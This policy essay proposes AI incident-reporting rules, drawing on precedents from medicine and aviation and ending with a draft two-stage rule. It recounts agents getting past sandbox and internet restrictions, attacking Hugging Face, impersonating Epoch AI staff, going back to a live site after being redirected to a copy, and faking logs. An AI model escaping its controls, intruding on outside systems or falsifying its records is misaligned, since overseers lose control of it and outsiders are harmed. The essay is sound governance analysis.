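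OpenAI gave notice of the Medicare breach after 84 days. A 72-hour limit, counted from detection, would have brought that notice forward by 77 days if OpenAI detected the breach on day four, but by only one day if it did so on day 80. Without the detection date, nobody can judge whether OpenAI needed better monitoring or a stricter deadline, so Australia's regulator should ask for the dates of the breach and its detection in every report.

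Slow detection also gives an agent time to repeat its actions. An alert after the visa applications in May might have prevented those in August. The applications did little damage, but an agent with access to a hospital's records or a bank's payment system could do much more in three months.

Victims cannot be relied on to notice such incidents first. Hugging Face detected the July attack itself, but the Philadelphia police had the false tip in their records and no reason to look at it again after the filter marked it as spam. Anthropic gave them the date, which let them find the tip and confirm that it had gone no further.

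An organisation that deletes its records too soon cannot make that check. If a website keeps access logs for 30 days and the developer reports an intrusion after 81 days, the owner has only the developer's account of what the agent did. The TechRadar article therefore advises companies to keep their own logs for longer and out of the agents' reach, and to treat an agent's description of its actions as a claim that needs evidence. This is sensible, though it makes the victims pay for extra storage because developers are slow to report intrusions.

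The total number of incidents is also uncertain. Between July and October, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed about 30 cases of unauthorised actions during training or evaluation, according to TechRadar, and about half of them reached an outside party. The author's own tally is more than 80. Part of the gap may come from different counting methods, since the 20 visa applications could be one incident or 20. But developers' announcements are probably incomplete as well, since CNA reports that AI companies disclosed some breakouts only after independent researchers had discovered them.

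## Applying the precedents to the next AI reporting rule

Since July 2026, researchers, AI companies and California's government have proposed stricter rules for reporting AI incidents. They disagree about which events developers should report, who should investigate and what protection developers should get in return. Most of these questions have already come up in medicine and aviation, but some of the answers used there depend on conditions that don't hold for AI.

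None of the proposals is law yet. California's proposals come from a state report that four outside experts advised on. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists them: mandatory standards, independent testing throughout a model's development, wider incident reporting, and emergency power to shut down dangerous models. They need the legislature's approval, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Anthropic has given members of Congress a draft federal bill, which the law firm Baker Botts describes in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). According to the newsletter article *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?*, OpenAI called in September for mandatory national rules, including incident reporting, and dropped its opposition to four California bills.

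### Whether harm must have occurred

GovAI recommends that developers report near misses as well as harm. Arnold and Llerena would require a report whenever a developer loses control of a model or a model deceives its developer, even if nobody is hurt. They would also require reports of other events likely to change what governments believe about the risks, such as unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced hacking ability or a security failure. They object that current laws require a report only if the developer judges that an incident shows a greater catastrophic risk, although officials often need the report to find that out.

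*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of California's law, describes a related dilemma in regulating AI, which changes so quickly that early rules may entrench bad policies, while late ones may leave people exposed to serious harm. Reports of near misses would give legislators evidence before anyone is hurt.

The crash of TWA flight 514 supports this argument. A United crew had survived the same misunderstanding weeks earlier, and TWA's pilots never heard about it. But near misses are harder to identify in AI than in aviation. A pilot who narrowly misses a mountain knows what nearly happened, while nobody can say how close an agent came to causing a disaster when it tried to open a blocked website. A rule that relied on the term "near miss" could therefore cover almost anything or almost nothing. The International Health Regulations avoid this problem for smallpox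 by naming the disease. An AI rule could similarly name events that staff can observe, such as an agent getting past a security limit or entering another company's system.

*Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes an event of this kind that took place in October. Trajectory Labs, which evaluates AI models, gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, for benchmark answers that did not exist. They tried to trick its database into running their commands and impersonated Epoch's staff. Trajectory redirected them to a local copy of the site, but they recognised it as a copy and twice went back to the real one.

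The agents harmed nobody, and no law required a report, but both organisations published accounts. Neely argues that each was open because it knew the other would publish. That may be right here, but that pressure is absent when the other party notices nothing, as with the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

A shorter deadline speeds up reporting, but only a lower threshold makes more incidents reportable. California's experts would cut the time for reporting a critical safety incident from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. If the definition of such an incident stayed the same, state officials could still conclude that an attack like the one on Hugging Face did not have to be reported.

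### Copies that fail together

A low threshold could produce more reports than officials can handle, and AI increases that risk because a developer may run thousands of copies of one model. About 1,200 agents used OpenAI's message board in July. If each agent's use had counted as a separate incident, a single problem would have produced about 1,200 reports. Events with the same cause should therefore go in one report that states how many agents took part.

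A good safety record is also less reassuring when an agent runs as many copies, because one fault can affect them all. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 copies, and each has an independent chance of one in 1,000 of causing harm in any month. The average is one harm a month, and the chance of a year without any is about six in a million. Now suppose the only risk is a faulty update that makes every copy cause harm at once, with a chance of one in 1,000 each month. The average is still one harm a month, but the chance of a harmless year is 98.8 per cent. A harmless year therefore practically rules out independent failures at this rate, but is almost no evidence against a shared one.

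Every 737 MAX had the same MCAS software, but a sensor had to fail on each aircraft separately before MCAS could bring it down. OpenAI's agents could pass a method of attack to each other in messages. But because the copies are similar, a developer that finds a fix can apply it to every copy it runs.

### Training, evaluation and internal use

GovAI also wants the rules to cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Some earlier proposals did not. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) compares AI with nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research, but its reporting duty starts only after deployment. That duty would probably not have covered the Hugging Face attack, which came mostly from an unreleased model.

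Drug trials are a better precedent because sponsors must report unexpected reactions long before a drug goes on sale. People know least about a drug's dangers while it is still experimental, and the same is true of an AI model before its release. Arnold and Llerena add that developers' internal models are often more capable than public ones and may run with fewer safeguards.

The comparison is weaker on consent. Jesse Gelsinger had signed a form that described some of the trial's risks, whereas Hugging Face hadn't agreed to anything. A laboratory can test a donor's stool for resistant bacteria without infecting people nearby, but a test of an AI agent can itself cause the harm it checks for. After the October incident, Epoch proposed three minimum standards for evaluators: informed consent before a test, active monitoring during it and full reporting afterwards. Evaluators can't get consent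 from every company an agent might attack, so they will have to rely mainly on monitoring to protect those companies.

Developers might also respond to a reporting duty by looking less closely for problems. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a duty arises only when a company carries out a risk assessment, the company has a reason to skip the assessment or do it badly. Surgeons in 1991 had a similar reason to avoid an HIV test. A reporting rule therefore needs a minimum standard for monitoring, so that developers can't reduce what they have to report by monitoring less.

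### Who investigates

Ziosi and colleagues describe California's approach as "trust but verify", a phrase from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Under this approach, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check that evidence. GovAI proposes strengthening these checks by requiring independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.

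The Florida dentist case supports this. CDC had a strong result, but it took an outside auditor, GAO, to point out that laboratory staff had known whose samples they were comparing. Outsiders had little chance to check the FAA's figure of 99 crews in 100 in the same way.

Independence is harder to arrange in AI because evaluators depend on developers for access and work. Rif Saurous of METR told California's senate that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories, CalMatters reports. California's experts want the state to license auditors and to consider assigning them to companies instead of letting companies choose. This would remove much of the pressure. UA.News reports that auditors would also have to give regulators unredacted findings.

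A government investigator may have conflicts of interest too. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the federal centre for AI standards, an independent division of the Commerce Department, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Anthropic's bill would have the same department register evaluators and receive incident reports. An investigator with a fixed term and its own budget would be easier to trust, especially if it had no part in promoting the industry.

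California's proposal would have the state's emergency office investigate after every shutdown order, but that trigger is too narrow. Hugging Face had already cut off the agents by 13 July, so nobody would have needed to order a shutdown, and the proposal would not have led to an investigation of the attack. The European AI Office has opened an investigation into it after judging OpenAI's disclosure insufficient, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

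An investigator also needs the power to ask questions a developer would rather leave out. Arnold and Llerena list many of these, including how hard it was to escape the sandbox, whether the instructions pushed the agents towards cheating, how the model differed from the public version, and whether staff had seen anything similar before. METR could answer only some of them in its inquiry at OpenAI, because it was there by invitation and had to work within the limits that came with it.

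### What evidence must survive

Massachusetts General Hospital could trace two infections because it had kept frozen stool, while the Florida dentist had thrown out his appointment books. GovAI recommends that rules specify what data developers must preserve. For an AI incident, a sensible list would include the agents' instructions, logs, messages and settings.

It should also include a copy of the exact version of the model, since developers often replace models within months. An investigator who arrives half a year later may find that the model no longer runs anywhere. With a copy, the investigator can repeat the incident in a secure environment, which CDC could not do with a human infection. The copy needs strong protection because a thief could use it to carry out similar attacks.

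Frozen medical samples have one great advantage over an agent's logs, which the agent itself may be able to falsify. About 7 per cent of the agents METR studied faked part of a record. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding results, can reward models for misleading testers and investigators, and that there is no reliable scientific method for minimising this problem. Developers can at least write logs to a system the agents cannot reach, and investigators can compare those logs with the victim's own records. OpenAI and Hugging Face made such a comparison when they matched the stolen credentials.

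How quickly a technology is replaced also affects how long officials can take to improve a rule. NIH spent two years rewriting its gene-therapy rule, and the treatments did not change much in that time. Arnold and Llerena would let agencies adjust AI reporting rules themselves and drop events that have become well understood. The drug-trial rule does something similar, because a reaction stops being "unexpected" once the sponsor adds it to the brochure. But each brochure covers only one drug, and an agency that stops requiring reports of a known AI behaviour should likewise probably require them again when a substantially different model appears.

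### Safe harbour and liability

Buie-Moltz (2026), in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*, quotes Timothy Laseter, a business professor who fears that companies will hide weaknesses if reporting them automatically brings punishment or a shutdown. This is a serious worry. In the same week as California's recommendations, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI to hold it legally responsible for its agents' attacks. The lawsuit gave any developer with an unreported incident a new reason to keep quiet.

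GovAI proposes piloting safe harbours. An earlier proposal, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, would protect companies from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also suggests a kind of bond that developers would pay before joining and get back gradually if they participated in good faith, so they could lose money by failing to report.

The White House's task force has encouraged regulators to relax enforcement, but accounts differ on who would benefit. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes relief for companies whose defences an AI attack has overwhelmed. Shorouk News' *US Recommendation to AI Companies on Reporting Cybersecurity Incidents*, an Arabic summary of a Bloomberg story, describes 12-month limits on liability meant to encourage AI companies to report. The official statement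 in CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* mentions providers of critical infrastructure, which fits Geller's account better. The difference matters because relief for a hacked bank gives an AI developer no reason to report incidents involving its own agents.

The FAA's waiver for pilots excludes accidents, which the authorities hear about anyway. The same exclusion would work badly for AI, because an agent can intrude on an outside system without the owner noticing, and the developer may be the only party who knows. A safe harbour for AI should cover incidents that affect outsiders, if the developer reports them on time. It should protect the developer from a regulator's fine but preserve the victim's right to sue.

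That limit means a developer can still save money by staying silent. In a hypothetical case, a developer discovers that its agent has caused $5 million of damage to a company that hasn't noticed. The developer will have to pay if the company learns of the incident, and there is a 10 per cent chance that this happens without a report. Staying silent has an expected cost of $0.5 million, while reporting costs $5 million even if the regulator waives every fine. The fine for concealment would have to exceed $45 million to make silence the more expensive choice, but California's maximum is $1 million.

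If auditors and better monitoring raised the chance of discovery to 90 per cent, a fine of about $0.6 million would be enough. Immunity from fines is therefore a weaker incentive than a high chance of discovery. Pilots faced a different choice because most of their mistakes injured nobody and reporting one exposed them to little besides the FAA's penalty.

Fischer and Presta point out that developers are mostly not legally responsible when agents hack on their own, because the main US hacking law requires proof of intentional access. If courts agree, fear of liability does little to justify not reporting incidents, but legislators will have to take that fear more seriously if Bonta's lawsuit succeeds.

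### What becomes public

Arnold and Llerena want governments to share reports with other officials who can use them and, where safe, with the public. They note that outside experts, including employees of OpenAI's competitors, worked out many of the important questions about the July attack because they could discuss it openly. But they want firm protection for trade secrets, and suggest that companies could sometimes submit anonymous, combined reports.

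The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes a private channel through which companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have already agreed to share vulnerabilities, threats and worrying new capabilities, but how they use it is unclear. The public also can't rely on companies to volunteer such information. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and Fischer and Presta report that Google told the public nearly two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

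The AI Incident Database, an archive of harms involving AI, credits much of aviation's safety record to archiving and analysing failures. Public reports would also help insurers, who will otherwise struggle to price an AI company's risks or demand better safeguards. Neely recalls that fire insurers funded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 because nobody else was testing whether electrical devices would burn buildings down.

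Gene therapy offers a reasonable model for protecting trade secrets, since a regulator can publish an analysed report without revealing a company's manufacturing methods. Security details need more caution than reports of a patient's death, because a criminal can use a published software flaw to break into any company that hasn't repaired it. Officials should warn those companies privately and publish the flaw later. They also need a deadline for publication, or a company could keep an embarrassing report secret by leaving the flaw unrepaired.

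California's law guarantees the public only combined annual figures, which would reveal too little. If the state announced 12 incidents, readers couldn't tell whether 12 developers had one each or one developer had all 12.

### Smaller developers and open models

According to Baker Botts, Anthropic's framework would cover only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. Matias and Zhang think the computing power used in training is a poor guide to the danger from agents. They would rather consider how autonomous an agent is, where it works and what tools it can use. They cite a June 2026 University of Toronto experiment in which researchers showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changed its strategy as it spread.

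Stool transplants support their argument. OpenBiome, the largest stool bank, was already screening for resistant bacteria when a hospital that made its own capsules was not. The danger to a patient depended on the donor's bacteria, and the producer's size did not predict it.

The FDA could write to everyone running a stool-transplant trial, but no regulator has a list of everyone who has downloaded an open model. The model's developer usually cannot see what people do with it either. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting to cover the whole supply chain, which could include hosting services, makers of agent tools and companies that use agents. This will work only if investigators can trace an agent to the people running it, as they can trace a medicine by its lot number. More reliable attribution, which GovAI recommends, would help, although a criminal would presumably remove any label.

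*Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?* warns that audits and compliance duties favour large laboratories, which can afford the lawyers. If a full report takes 200 hours, it occupies one employee for five weeks, which is a tenth of the workforce at a company of ten but a negligible share at a company of 5,000. The fairest compromise is probably to require a short notice from anyone whose agent enters an outsider's system, but full reports and audits only from large developers, unless the regulator asks a smaller one for more.

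### The case for a narrow rule

A strict reporting rule can slow the response to an emergency. The engineers who know most about an attack should be stopping it, and writing a detailed report on the first day takes them away from that work. Arnold and Llerena accept this, and would let a company send a simple notice first and a thorough report afterwards if fuller reporting would interfere with its response.

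The direct workload looks manageable if the threshold is sensible. Four large developers disclosed about 30 cases between July and October, or roughly 90 a year. At 200 hours each, full reports would take 18,000 hours a year, the work of about nine full-time employees. But a rule that counted every blocked attempt to reach a forbidden website could produce far more reports. If one developer carried out a million agent runs a month and one in 500 included such an attempt, that developer alone would file 2,000 reports a month. NIH narrowed its gene-therapy rule when it expected only 23 reports a week.

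Officials may also learn very little from more forms. Many of the reports NIH received after Gelsinger's death did not explain why the patient had died. Ziosi and colleagues list how to sort incident information among the choices California has to make early. If nobody has time to read the reports, developers will soon stop trying to make them useful.

Baker Botts adds that, judging by the laboratories' own disclosures, no incident has yet caused damage above $1 billion or widespread deaths. That is a fair reason to be careful with shutdown orders, which can hurt a company and its customers, but a much weaker reason against requiring a one-page notice.

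### A two-stage draft rule

The following draft combines a low threshold for a short notice with a slower and more demanding full report:

1. A large developer must report if an agent, without instruction, enters or acts on an outsider's system without permission or gets past a security limit inside the company. It must also report if staff stop a run because an agent's behaviour seems dangerous. The rule covers unreleased models, and nobody has to have been harmed.
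2. The developer sends a short notice to a named office within 72 hours of any employee or contractor seeing evidence of the event. The notice states what happened, when it began, when staff noticed it, whether it has stopped and who may be affected. The developer warns those people at the same time and need not know the cause.
3. It immediately preserves the logs, messages, instructions, settings and model version.
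4. It sends a full report, with a plan for repairs, within 30 days of the deadline for the notice. If an agent entered an outsider's system, an independent investigator gets access to the evidence.
5. Events with the same cause share one notice. Attempts that a working control blocked go into a quarterly total.
6. A developer that meets the deadlines pays no fine for the event, though victims can still sue. Deliberate silence carries a heavy fine.
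7. The office publishes a summary within 90 days of the full report and may hold back the details of weaknesses that nobody has yet repaired.

The named office matters because Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach by emailing a general public inbox, a month after discovering it. Australia heard twelve weeks after the breach, so about eight of those weeks passed before OpenAI discovered it. A 72-hour limit would have cut most of the remaining four.

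The table applies the draft to the Hugging Face incident. An OpenAI team saw an agent go online in late May, and the table assumes this happened on 26 May. It also assumes that staff discovered on 5 July that the agents controlled the internal service.

| Date (2026) | Event | Result under the draft rule |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent tried and failed to get around an internet restriction | No notice, one more in the quarterly total |
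| 26 May | A team had seen an agent use the message board and go online without permission | Notice due 29 May, full report due 28 June |
| 27 June | Other staff traced a security alert to agents using the message board | Addition to the report due the next day |
| 5 July | Staff found that agents controlled the internal service | Updated notice due 8 July |
| 19 July | A new alert led staff to the agents' activity | Notice due 22 July, full report due 21 August, independent investigation |

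The draft would have done little to speed up OpenAI's announcement, since the company told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public a day later. It would have required the full report five days before OpenAI published its own. Its larger effect would have been to give an investigator the right to examine OpenAI's safeguards and the warning signs from May, which METR's inquiry left out.

The notice in May could have mattered most. To write the full report, OpenAI would have had to find out by 28 June, 13 days before the attack began, how the message board worked. When the second group of employees came across the board on 27 June, they might have learned that colleagues were already investigating it, and might have advised stopping the evaluation.

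None of this is certain. The first team might not have recognised what it saw as reportable, and an official who read that some agents had been leaving each other notes might have filed the notice and done nothing more. But because the reporting deadline starts to run when any employee learns of an incident, the company has a strong reason to teach all its staff what to look for.

For the trivial event, suppose an agent in training tries to download a free software library from a blocked site, gets an error and finishes its task without the library. The draft requires no notice of the attempt, which only adds one to the quarterly total and takes almost no work to record.

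The attempt at OpenAI on 8 May would have looked almost the same. A threshold high enough to exclude thousands of harmless attempts would also exclude this attempt, the earliest sign of the July attack, and an official reading the total could not have picked it out. Missing it seems acceptable, because OpenAI's staff had much clearer evidence 18 days later.
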